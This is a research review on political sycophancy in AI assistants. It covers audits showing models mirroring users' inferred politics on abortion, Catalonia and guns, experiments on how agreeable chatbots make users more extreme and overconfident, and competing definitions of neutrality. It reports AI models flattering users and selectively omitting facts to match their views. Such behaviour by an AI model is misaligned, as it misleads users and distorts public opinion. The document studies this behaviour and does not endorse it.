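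In such an experiment, all participants would read a neutral summary of a little-known measure, such as a cap on rent increases. Some would then read that their own party, the other party, a panel of economists or an AI assistant supports it, others would read that the same source opposes it, and a control group would read neither. A random half of all participants would also read reasons for supporting or opposing the measure. Researchers could then compare the effect of each source alone with the effect of the argument alone.

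If the line about the assistant moved people as much as the line about their party, a one-word verdict on Measure K could influence Dana even if she never read the explanation, and withholding verdicts would remove a real source of influence. If the line had no effect without reasons, an assistant would influence people mostly through which facts it chose and how it presented them, and it would keep most of that influence even if it withheld its verdict.

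The hard part would be making the AI's position believable. Party positions are public, but the leading assistants usually decline to take sides, so participants might doubt that an assistant had endorsed anything. Researchers could let people ask the question themselves and program the assistant to reply in one line, without giving reasons. They would also need to ask about several policies, some familiar and some obscure, because a source that has no effect on opinions about abortion might still have a large effect on opinions about a rent cap.

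## What happens when an assistant agrees with its user, and when it resists

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers decided which side the AI would argue. In ordinary use, the user often reveals a side first, and the assistant then agrees, disagrees or takes no position. If Dana writes that a rent cap seems only fair, an assistant that mirrors her will describe Measure K more favourably than it would to her landlord. The effect on public opinion depends on how readily assistants mirror their users and how people react to agreement and disagreement. Researchers have mostly studied these two questions separately.

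### Why training produces agreement

Mirroring comes largely from sycophancy, a language model's trained tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. It then learns from questions paired with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of adding another question. In a later stage, it writes several answers to the same prompt, human raters rank them, and a second model learns to predict the rankings. The company then adjusts the first model to write answers that the second model predicts raters would rank highly. Timoneda traces sycophancy to this stage, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user.

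A weak preference can have a large effect. Suppose raters compare two answers that differ only in whether they agree with the user, and choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. The usual scoring method gives that answer an advantage of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. In the standard version of this training, the odds of the agreeing answer then rise by a factor of

e^(0.2/β),

where β is how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the factor is about 7.4, so a model that used to agree half the time would now agree 88% of the time. These figures are invented, and real training also rewards accuracy, which often pulls the other way.

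Earlier research supports this account. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites evidence that training on human ratings can increase sycophancy, and that training on example answers increased it on political questions when the model had information on whether the user was liberal or conservative. The effect of model size is less clear. *Framing the Narrative* cites work that found larger models more sycophantic, but research on longer conversations found them less so.

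### An audit that varied the user

The most detailed test of political mirroring is Timoneda's audit, released in September 2026. He ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, xAI's Grok 4.3, Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a harmless comparison, pineapple on pizza.

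In a typical conversation about abortion, the simulated user made small talk and gradually revealed a randomly assigned view, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The user then asked, "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer, without hinting at which answer they wanted. Finally, the user asked the system to rate the user's politics on a scale from conservative to liberal. The ratings followed the assigned views, so the systems had evidently inferred the user's politics. In some conversations, the user revealed no view and opened with the question.

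Two AI judges classified each answer as a position or a refusal, counting answers that described both sides without a verdict as refusals. They scored the positions from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The judges agreed on the classification 94% of the time. On a sample of 145 scored answers, 78% of their scores were within a point of a human coder's.

Timoneda calls an assistant's policy on whom it answers, what it says and what it conveys its speech regime. He distinguishes five:

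- An engager takes a position with most users and moves it towards each user's views.
- A fixed-position system takes a position with most users and gives them all the same one.
- An abstainer takes a position with almost nobody.
- A selective abstainer takes a position with some kinds of user and declines with others.
- A conditional engager seldom takes a position, but moves towards the user when it does.

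The table shows how the six systems behaved on abortion. The last two columns cover only conversations in which the user had revealed a view, and the averages count only answers that took a position.

| System | Regime on abortion | Refusals | Answers with a position | Range of average scores across the five kinds of user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | engager | 7% | 649 | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | selective abstainer | 92% | 65 | too few answers for most users |
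| Grok 4.3 | conditional engager | 85% | 122 | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | conditional engager | 76% | 178 | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | conditional engager | 78% | 135 | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Gemma 4 | abstainer | 100% | 0 | none |

GPT-5.5 told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases (8.40) and offered strong conservatives something like a compromise (4.82). Its first answers to users who had revealed nothing averaged 6.79. Grok gave conservative answers on average, even to strong liberals. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and about 3% of its answers to everyone else. The positions it gave strong conservatives were a mix of liberal and conservative, so it treated them differently without clearly taking their side.

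The averages for systems that mostly refused to take a position are based on very few answers. Grok and DeepSeek each took a position in only about 15% of their answers to strong conservatives, or roughly two dozen, some from the same conversation. Timoneda therefore calculated how far the gap between strong liberals and strong conservatives could shrink if the conversations in which the systems took a position were unrepresentative. Under fairly mild assumptions, the gap remained at least 7.8 points for DeepSeek and 3.3 for Grok, but could be zero for Claude.

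An assistant that declines a direct question may already have taken sides in its earlier replies. Timoneda also scored the replies to the user's earlier statements, an analysis he had not planned. By the last statement, DeepSeek's replies had an average score of 2.92 with strong conservatives and 6.91 with strong liberals, although it later refused about three quarters of the direct questions. Claude stayed neutral until strong conservatives summed up their view as a ban on abortion without exceptions. It then argued for exceptions, such as rape or an ectopic pregnancy. The judges scored this as a conservative position, although Claude was partly disagreeing with the user.

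The regimes also changed with the topic. On Catalan independence, DeepSeek took a position in most of its answers, and its average position ranged from 1.74 for strong opponents of independence to 9.81 for strong supporters. Claude took a position in only ten of 750 answers. Grok took a position in 56% of its answers to strong opponents and 5% of its answers to strong supporters.

### Pizza, climate change and Nazism

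All six systems shifted their answers towards the user's opinion of pineapple on pizza. Claude, which almost never took a position on Catalonia, averaged 8.2 out of 10 in favour of pineapple with users who liked it and 4.5 with users who didn't. Timoneda concludes that the systems' restraint on politics is a policy, not an inability to mirror users. The result shows that they can mirror users, but not whether a company planned each difference or training produced it by accident.

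On climate change, where 10 meant accepting the scientific consensus, GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave strong sceptics and strong believers nearly the same answer, close to 10. Gemma took no position in almost half of its answers to sceptics. Grok averaged 9.64 with users who had revealed nothing but 6.78 with strong sceptics. In about a quarter of its answers to sceptics, it called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. On vaccine safety, Grok departed further from the consensus, averaging 5.21 with strong sceptics and 3.71 with moderate ones, though only one AI judge scored that topic.

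Every system condemned Nazism in much the same terms whether the user was neutral or thought history had judged the Nazis too harshly. So mirroring has limits, at least where companies have an obvious interest in a firm answer.

### Guns, and a new version of Grok

At the end of the abortion conversations, the user asked whether people should have free access to guns, which neither side had mentioned. Only Grok's answers about guns followed the user's views on abortion. Of the 46 times it took a position with strong conservatives, it answered with a plain "Yes" 16 times, but it never did so with liberals. An assistant may therefore infer a whole political outlook from one opinion and apply it to the next question. The evidence is thin, because the pattern was not statistically significant under one of the two judges' scores and the question came just after the system had guessed the user's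 politics, when mirroring was most likely.

Timoneda had also run the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026. Grok 3 moved towards users on both sides, averaging 9.24 with strong liberals and 1.90 with moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 averaged 4.41 with strong liberals, 3.58 with moderate conservatives and 0.83 with strong conservatives, so it had largely stopped accommodating liberals. (A single judge scored this comparison, so the figures for Grok 4.3 differ slightly from those in the table.) Counting every refusal as a 5 hides most of the change, since the overall averages are then 5.10 and 4.72. In some groups, very few answers took a position. Grok 3 did so in only two of its 150 answers to strong conservatives. Nobody outside xAI can tell whether the company intended the change.

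This is also a reason not to assume the other results still hold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since July. Timoneda also accessed the three closed commercial models through programming interfaces (APIs), which may lack some of the instructions and filters in the ordinary apps.

### Labels, opinions and arguments

Timoneda's users revealed their politics through opinions they gave over several messages, but a user can do so in a single sentence. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) collected 30,990 answers from six models to multiple-choice political questions. Before some of the questions, the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican or a progressive Democrat. The table covers the 500 questions that most divide the American parties.

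| How the asker introduced themselves | Questions on which the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' |
|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

By their main measure, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left, partly because the models started close to the Democrats and had little room to move further left. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models were also already adapting their answers to the person they assumed was asking. When asked which answer the asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time even if the asker hadn't introduced themselves, and they usually guessed that the asker was a researcher, pollster or academic. However, a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what causes that behaviour.

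Timoneda found no such imbalance in GPT-5.5's answers on abortion. Its answers moved about 1.6 points towards strong liberals and 2.0 towards strong conservatives, compared with its answer to a user who had revealed nothing. The format may explain why this result differs. A model that must reply with a single letter can't easily decline or compromise, and it may treat "as a conservative Republican" partly as an instruction to answer like one.

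A description of the user's politics and an opinion the user states can also affect the same model differently. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 450 policy dilemmas. Each prompt included a description of the user's political type, a first-person opinion about the issue, both, or neither. The models that the description moved most tended to be the ones that the opinion moved least. On a scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right), Kimi K2.5's answers to right-wing and left-wing types differed by as much as 15.8 points, but it moved slightly against opinions the user stated. Llama 3.3 showed the opposite pattern, with 4.6 points for the description and 10.3 for the opinion.

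Models sometimes followed the description of a user over the opinion the user stated. When a user described as a committed conservative gave a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and one of OpenAI's open models moved about seven points to the right. Mirroring based on a description is also harder to notice. The share of answers that left out one side's facts rose from 9% to 28% when users stated an opinion, but to 20% when the prompt contained only a description. AI wrote the dilemmas and scored the answers, and the judges agreed less when a prompt contained both a description and an opinion, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

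Arguing with a model tends to produce more agreement than asking for its opinion. For *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had an AI play users who discussed 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese with 13 assistants, for five rounds each. They counted an assistant as mirroring if it ended up endorsing a claim with a user who supported it and rejecting the same claim with a user who opposed it. The median assistant mirrored users on 50% of topics when they asked for its opinion, and on 79% when they argued their case without asking. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 21% to 87%. But Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below 8%, and Kimi K2 fell from 32% to 24%, so companies can evidently build models that resist.

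Giving way to an argument isn't always sycophantic. *FIGS* (2026), a paper on testing sycophancy over several turns, criticizes an earlier test in which the user only repeats an objection and any change of position counts as a failure. Such a test can't distinguish a model that sensibly ignores empty pressure from one that ignores good reasons. The users in Nogueira and colleagues' study did give reasons, and a person who heard five rounds of argument from one side might well be persuaded. An assistant has less justification for giving way, because it can supply the other side's case itself. If it accepts both cases in separate conversations, each user hears only that their own case is convincing.

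All four audits used scripts or simulated users. In the preliminary results described earlier, which came from real ChatGPT users, memory of past conversations moved the assistant's election answers only slightly towards the user's party. Mirroring in everyday use may therefore be much weaker than the audits suggest, at least when the cues to the user's politics come from memory and not from the current conversation.

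### What agreement does to people

Whether or not mirroring is common, experiments have tested how a chatbot's agreement affects users. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 Americans. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, participants rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, then discussed it with GPT-4o. The chatbot either had no special instructions, validated their view, questioned it, or talked about cats and dogs instead. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

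Chatbots that agreed with users made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while those that disagreed made them less so. People enjoyed the chatbots that agreed with them more, and picked them when given a choice. They also saw these chatbots as unbiased and the ones that disagreed as highly biased. Agreement also raised people's opinion of their own intelligence and empathy.

The third experiment, which used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts for or against the participant's view, and others praised or disputed the view without giving any facts. The change in attitudes came mainly from one-sided facts, and the enjoyment came mainly from validation. So an assistant can make Dana more extreme without flattering her, by telling her only what supports a rent cap.

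Users become overconfident if they mistake an assistant that echoes them for an independent adviser. Suppose Dana is 60% sure that the cap is a good idea, and the assistant agrees. If she believes that it agrees with 90% of users who are right and 20% of those who are wrong, she should now be 87% sure. If it actually agrees with 80% of those who are wrong, she should be only 63% sure. Rathje and colleagues' participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased, so they would probably have made the larger adjustment.

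The same thing can happen without politics. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with an AI's help. An ordinary chatbot raised their confidence about as much as one told to confirm their guesses. Suppose the rule is "any rising numbers" and a person guesses "even numbers that rise by two". If the assistant suggests 8, 10, 12, which fits both rules, she becomes more confident in her wrong guess. Only an example that fits the real rule but not hers, such as 3, 7, 20, would help her find the mistake.

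Some of the evidence about trust and repeated use comes from personal quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people read about a dispute or discuss one of their own with an AI. According to The Decoder, those who got agreeable answers were 43 to 62% more convinced that they were right in imagined disputes and 25% more convinced in real ones. They were also 10 to 28% less willing to apologize or make amends. Cheng and her colleagues found that people were more willing to use the agreeable AI again. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* adds that participants rated the agreeable answers as better and more trustworthy. These figures may not apply to politics, because people have more at stake in a personal quarrel than in most ballot measures.

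By contrast, Luettgau and colleagues detected no extra effect when they told GPT-4o to support what users already believed. But they measured belief in factual statements after people had done research, whereas Rathje and colleagues measured how strongly people held opinions. Agreement may strengthen people's commitment to a policy more than it changes their factual beliefs.

### What disagreement does to people

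Disagreement can change minds, as the conspiracy dialogues and persuasion experiments found, but it may also make some people hold their views more firmly. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans rated how much the government should spend on defence before and after talking to a chatbot. All the chatbots gave the same accurate facts. One was neutral, one appealed to pacifist values to argue for less spending, and one appealed to conservative values to argue for more.

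On average, opinion moved in the direction the chatbot favoured. But about a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured less spending, and more than half of liberals resisted the one that favoured more, and these people reinforced their original positions. Wise and colleagues call the study exploratory. It covers one issue and one conversation per person with GPT-4-turbo, a model from 2024. It excludes 178 people who dropped out or didn't complete enough of the task. Some people would also have changed their ratings in either direction by chance.

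The study gives little support for the idea that people with extreme views become more entrenched when challenged, though results like this are sometimes read that way. It compared people whose values the chatbot shared with people whose values it opposed, not moderates with extremists. Large experiments have also found that factual corrections rarely backfire, and Rathje and colleagues found that disagreement made attitudes less extreme on average, though some individuals may have moved the other way.

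A more common effect of disagreement is probably a loss of trust. People regarded disagreeable chatbots as highly biased, and an AI became less persuasive when DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people about its political bias. These results suggest that an assistant that keeps correcting a user will gradually lose some of its influence over her. But the disagreeable chatbots were instructed to challenge people whatever their view. An assistant that disagrees only when it has good evidence might lose less trust.

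### Two routes to influence

An assistant can therefore influence opinion by mirroring its users or by resisting them, but the effects on the public differ. Suppose Dana's support for Measure K is 65 out of 100 and her landlord's is 35. A mirroring assistant moves each three points further the way they already lean. A resisting assistant gives both a mildly sceptical view, 40 on the same scale, and each moves a fifth of the way towards it.

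| | Dana | Landlord | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65 | 35 | 50 | 30 |
| After the mirroring assistant | 68 | 32 | 50 | 36 |
| After the resisting assistant | 60 | 36 | 48 | 24 |

In this invented example, the mirroring assistant leaves the average unchanged but drives the two users apart, while the resisting assistant lowers the average and brings them closer. Mirroring might still affect an election by making supporters more likely to vote. The resisting assistant acts more like a newspaper because it gives everyone the same cue. Any mistake in that cue pushes everyone in the same direction, but people can compare what it told them.

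Most of the steps from mirroring to polarization have direct evidence. The audits show that some assistants gave different political answers to different users, and the experiments show that a short conversation with an agreeable chatbot makes opinions more extreme. But no published study seems to have followed people who use an ordinary assistant for months to see whether mirroring polarizes them. The evidence that resistance makes people leave is also indirect. People prefer agreeable chatbots when an experimenter offers a choice, but nobody seems to have measured how many stop using an assistant because it disagreed with them about politics.

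If they do stop, companies have a commercial reason to build assistants that agree. But too much flattery can harm a product, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. Rathje and colleagues' third experiment suggests a compromise, since people enjoyed the validation but changed their opinions mostly because of the one-sided facts. An assistant could tell Dana that her worry about losing her flat is reasonable and then give her the evidence on both sides of the rent cap. She might enjoy that conversation nearly as much without becoming more extreme, but this would need to be tested.

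## Can neutrality be defined and measured?

Many people would call an assistant neutral if it gave Dana the evidence on both sides of the rent cap, but others wouldn't, partly because they mean something different by "neutral." People use the word in at least five senses, which the table applies to Dana's question about Measure K.

| Sense of "neutral" | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Explain both campaigns' cases with the same care and hold their claims to the same standard of evidence |
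| Equal effect | Move as many readers towards "yes" as towards "no" |
| Equal approval | Give an answer that equal shares of supporters and opponents consider fair to their side |
| Midpoint | Recommend something in between, such as a cap of 6% instead of 3% |
| No position | Give no verdict |

Suppose that most studies of similar cities find that rent caps reduce building. An assistant that treats the campaigns equally will report this, which will probably move more readers towards "no" than towards "yes". To even out the effect, it would have to play down the studies or search harder for arguments in favour of the cap, and then it would no longer be treating the campaigns equally. Supporters of the cap may also find the answer less fair than opponents do. Recommending a 6% cap, which neither campaign wants, is itself a verdict. So an assistant can't be neutral in all five senses at once,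 and a critic who calls it biased may be using a different sense of neutrality from its maker.

Philosophers have had a similar disagreement about the state. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls wrote that a neutral state doesn't set out to favour any one "comprehensive doctrine", meaning a person's general view of what is right and good in life. He accepted that even a just state will affect which doctrines gain followers, and thought it futile to try to prevent this. Joseph Raz, a critic of state neutrality, defined it by effect in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). By his definition, a neutral party deliberately helps or hinders each side to the same degree. An assistant that honestly reports the studies on rent caps could meet Rawls's standard and fail Raz's. Raz also thought neutrality can be a matter of degree, which is more useful for judging assistants than a yes or no.

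### Is neutrality impossible?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no AI system can be completely neutral, then take up Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees. Some parts of their argument are much stronger than others.

Fisher and colleagues point out that neutrality itself promotes certain values, such as tolerance and civility, but they acknowledge that a limited kind of neutrality may be possible for people who accept those values. Both campaigns over Measure K can accept them, just as two teams can accept a referee who cares about fair play. Fisher and colleagues' point has more force when one side rejects tolerance, because an assistant can't be neutral between a movement that wants to silence its opponents and those opponents.

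They also argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are political positions too. This is a good objection to defining neutrality as the midpoint, but it doesn't apply to an assistant that describes the case for each side and recommends nothing.

In their view, staying silent doesn't solve the problem either, because inaction favours the stronger side. If the landlords' association has spent ten times as much as the tenants, an assistant that refuses to discuss Measure K leaves that advantage in place. But the assistant didn't create the advantage, and someone who defines neutrality as equal treatment need not ask it to correct the imbalance.

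Nobody can be certain whether an assistant is neutral, because its effects are hard to predict and its makers' intentions are hard to know. That doesn't make neutrality impossible, and researchers can reduce the uncertainty without knowing the makers' intentions. They can send the same question from simulated users with different politics and compare the answers, or randomly assign people to talk to an assistant and measure how their opinions change.

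The technical argument is that the people who choose the training material and rate the answers usually have some bias, and that a model's answers vary by chance. A model could therefore be neutral on average and still slant a particular answer, which matters to Dana because she may ask only once. For an election, a consistent bias from training is worse, because chance variation mostly cancels out over thousands of users.

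The argument shows that an assistant cannot be neutral in every sense, towards every view and in every answer. It leaves open whether an assistant can be very nearly neutral between two campaigns in one chosen sense.

### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques for getting closer to neutrality. They judge each by whether it gives users helpful information, avoids harm, is clear, treats viewpoints fairly and leaves users in control.

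| Technique | What it involves | Does well on | Does badly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | safety, clarity, fairness | usefulness, control |
| Avoidance | It gives related information instead of an answer | usefulness, safety, fairness | clarity, control |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | usefulness, fairness, control | safety, clarity |
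| Output transparency | It labels a biased answer as biased | usefulness, clarity, control | safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | It answers every user alike and treats similar topics alike | usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness | control |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's politics | usefulness, clarity, control | safety, fairness |
| System transparency | Its maker publishes its overall biases | usefulness, clarity, control | safety, fairness |
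| Neutrality through diversity | Many assistants with different biases compete | usefulness, fairness, control | safety, clarity |

Refusal is easy to understand, but it could keep members of a minority from learning their rights, and an assistant that refuses only one side's questions is slanted overall. Avoiding a question can also suggest an opinion by accident. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the assistant replies that the current share is 30%, the user may think the assistant endorses that figure.

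Reasonable pluralism is close to the reticent answer of the first view. It depends on someone deciding which views are reasonable, tends to produce long answers, and can make weak claims look as credible as strong ones. Labelling an answer as biased avoids that problem but doesn't remove the answer's influence, as Fisher's earlier experiment on biased models suggested. Publishing a system's biases has the same advantage and the same limit. Fisher and colleagues suggest doing this with a "political nutrition label" that would list a model's leanings on economic and social questions and their possible sources, and would differ by country and language.

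Diversity is another name for the fourth view. They add that it requires assistants whose biases differ and are public, but most models at the time had a liberal bias that their makers seldom disclosed.

Uniform neutrality fails on only one of the five standards, because an assistant that gives everyone the same answer can't recommend a candidate who suits a particular user. Reflective neutrality takes its name from therapists who repeat a patient's thoughts back to them without judging. It is hard to see both as approximations of the same ideal. In the notation of the paper, uniform neutrality requires

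M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L),

where M is the system, x is the question, and K and L are two sets of information about the user. The answer should hardly change when the user does. Reflective neutrality requires it to change. This is the mirroring that made people more extreme in the experiments with agreeable chatbots, so it seems better to call it personalization than neutrality.

Fisher and colleagues also tested which techniques models used. On political opinion questions, GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21% of its answers and Llama 3.3 in about 8%. GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, and checks of small samples by human annotators showed 75% agreement. The models are also old now, but the result still suggests that a company can make a model reticent on nearly all standard questions.

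### Equal approval from opposing sides

Most of these techniques start from what the assistant does, but *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) starts from what people on each side think of the answer. The paper first argues that neutrality can't mean never changing anyone's mind. Suppose a company trained its assistant so that conversations had no effect on how people intended to vote. If a user began to change her mind for a good reason, the assistant would have to argue against her, hide information from her or even lie.

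Stray cites an experiment in which conversations with several models raised people's stated intention to vote for Joe Biden by up to two points. He thinks this doesn't prove that the models were biased, because people may have responded to good arguments rather than to an account that left out important facts.

Under his own definition, researchers ask people on each side of a dispute whether an answer fairly includes their perspective, alongside others. The best answer is the one that the same share of each side approves, with that share as high as possible. He calls this maximum equal approval and describes it as a way to quantify Wikipedia's policy that the main participants in a dispute should recognize their views in the article. The table uses invented figures to show how four answers about Measure K might score.

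| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly argues for the cap | 85% | 25% |
| Says almost nothing | 20% | 20% |
| Gives both cases in full | 60% | 60% |
| Gives both cases in full, with better local figures | 70% | 65% |

By Stray's definition, the third answer is better than the first two. If approval must be exactly equal, it is also better than the fourth, although both sides like the fourth more. A sensible version of the definition would rank answers by their approval from the side that likes them less, and the fourth would then come first. This seems consistent with Stray's stated aim, "the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously".

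Approval doesn't require agreement, so a persuasive answer can still meet the definition. A landlord might grant that the assistant described his case well even if his tenants voted "yes" after reading it. Stray bases the definition on the equal dignity of people who hold opposing views, and it doesn't treat the views themselves as equally good.

Maximum equal approval can favor a false answer when one side rejects a fact. One example is the claim that fraud decided the 2020 American presidential election. Suppose that 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans approve of an answer that calls the claim false and explains why people believe it, while 45% of each party approve of one that calls the evidence evenly divided. The standard would pick the second answer because both parties approve of it equally, even though the evidence is not evenly divided.

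Stray expects such cases to be less common than they seem, because people who care about accuracy will disapprove of an answer that omits important evidence. But they can only disapprove of an omission if they know about the evidence. It would be better to reject inaccurate answers first and then choose the remaining one with the highest equal approval. In the election example, an accurate answer that explains what made people suspicious would probably win more Republican approval than an equally accurate one that mocks them. Somebody would then have to judge accuracy, though, which surveys were supposed to make less necessary.

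Stray discusses a more extreme case, the shape of the earth. He would normally leave out the arguments that it is flat, because time is short and the evidence against them is overwhelming. But he would include the best of them for a user who believes them, hoping that the arguments for a round earth would convince her. Giving different users different answers conflicts with uniform neutrality. Elsewhere he argues that everyone should get the same answer about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to, after research found that models answered differently in Armenian and Azerbaijani.

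Approval may also be low whatever the assistant writes. People who feel strongly about a subject tend to think that even careful coverage is biased against them, which researchers call the hostile media effect. Stray suggests that the best possible answer to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win only 20% approval from each side. If campaigners knew that approval ratings shaped the answers, they could call every answer unfair until the answers shifted toward their views.

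### Questionnaires and referendums

The oldest way to measure slant is to give a model a political questionnaire and see whose answers it matches. Most chat models come out left of centre, though how far left they appear depends partly on the comparison group. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers told models to answer 46 policy questions from a large national survey as if they were American voters. Every model came out on the Democratic side, and Grok models were the most conservative on average. The models looked more moderate when compared with legislators and judges.

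A model's questionnaire answers may also fail to predict its answers on real decisions. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models the questionnaire from the Swiss voting advice site Smartvote and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. The models all clustered left of the parliament's centre and tended to agree most with the left-wing parties. He then gave nine leading models the government's official summaries of 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and told them to vote yes or no.

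The comparison covers eight models because Gemini refused almost every time. On the questionnaire, the models' answers agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with Die Mitte, a centrist party. On the referendums, their votes agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict whether its referendum votes would match the left or the right, but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

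Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 referendums and Mistral's model on 40. Both rejected conservative proposals about as often as progressive ones, so Barmettler attributes the pattern to an aversion to change. Such a model would look conservative on a questionnaire made up mostly of progressive proposals, and vice versa. Some models' votes also varied across Switzerland's four national languages. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in all four languages 98% of the time, but Mistral's model did so only half the time.

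I doubt the referendum results show as much moderation as they seem to. GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority 47 times out of 48, including on 92% of the close votes. That is suspiciously high for a model judging each proposal on its merits, and the referendum outcomes may have been in its training data. Centrist parties are often on the winning side, so a model that had memorized the outcomes would look centrist. The switch from a four-point scale to yes or no may also have affected the comparison.

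Both tests are unrealistic, because few people ask an assistant for a one-word vote. Models may also adjust their answers to whoever they infer is asking, as Törnberg and Schimmel suggested. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a more realistic test, done before this autumn's Swedish election. Researchers gave six models 77 writing tasks, such as opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 issues. They classified about 148,000 texts as for, against or neutral, and compared them with the parties' positions. The models favoured no single party and usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT's texts were mostly neutral, while Grok's deviated on migration, crime and gender. This is evidence of neutrality only in the midpoint sense, because the political middle differs between Sweden and the United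 States.

### The companies' own tests

OpenAI's test measures how ChatGPT responds to political pressure from the user. Its roughly 500 prompts cover 100 topics, with five versions of each, ranging from liberal to conservative and strongly worded at both ends. In the neutral version on immigration, for example, the user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the strongly worded conservative version, the user calls immigration an invasion and asks why the military isn't making the border safer.

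In OpenAI's test of political bias, an AI grader, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. In October 2025, OpenAI reported worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and about 30% less bias in the GPT-5 models. OpenAI's own reference answers also scored above 0. Strongly worded liberal prompts produced more bias than strongly worded conservative ones.

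The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses would be higher. If about 4% of responses are political, roughly the share Zu found in his collections of conversations, the limit is about one political response in 400. That would still be low, but the estimate relies on OpenAI's definition of bias and its own grader. The test also leaves out answers based on web search and concentrates on American English.

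In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic tested models with 1,350 pairs of requests it had written on 150 topics. Each pair asked for similar help from opposing political perspectives. For example, one request might ask for an essay favouring Democratic health policy and the other for one favouring Republican health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also recorded how often each model mentioned opposing views and how often it refused.

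| Model | Pairs handled even-handedly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic ran Claude with its standing instructions, which ask for even-handedness, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. It acknowledges that such instructions can make an appreciable difference, so GPT-5 might have done better in its ordinary app. To check the grader, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the same answers. The two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise.

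Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Two AI graders can also agree because they make the same mistake. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested how models classify news articles by political leaning. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they recognized 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Comparing two answers is a different task, but these errors are a reason to check AI graders against people from both parties.

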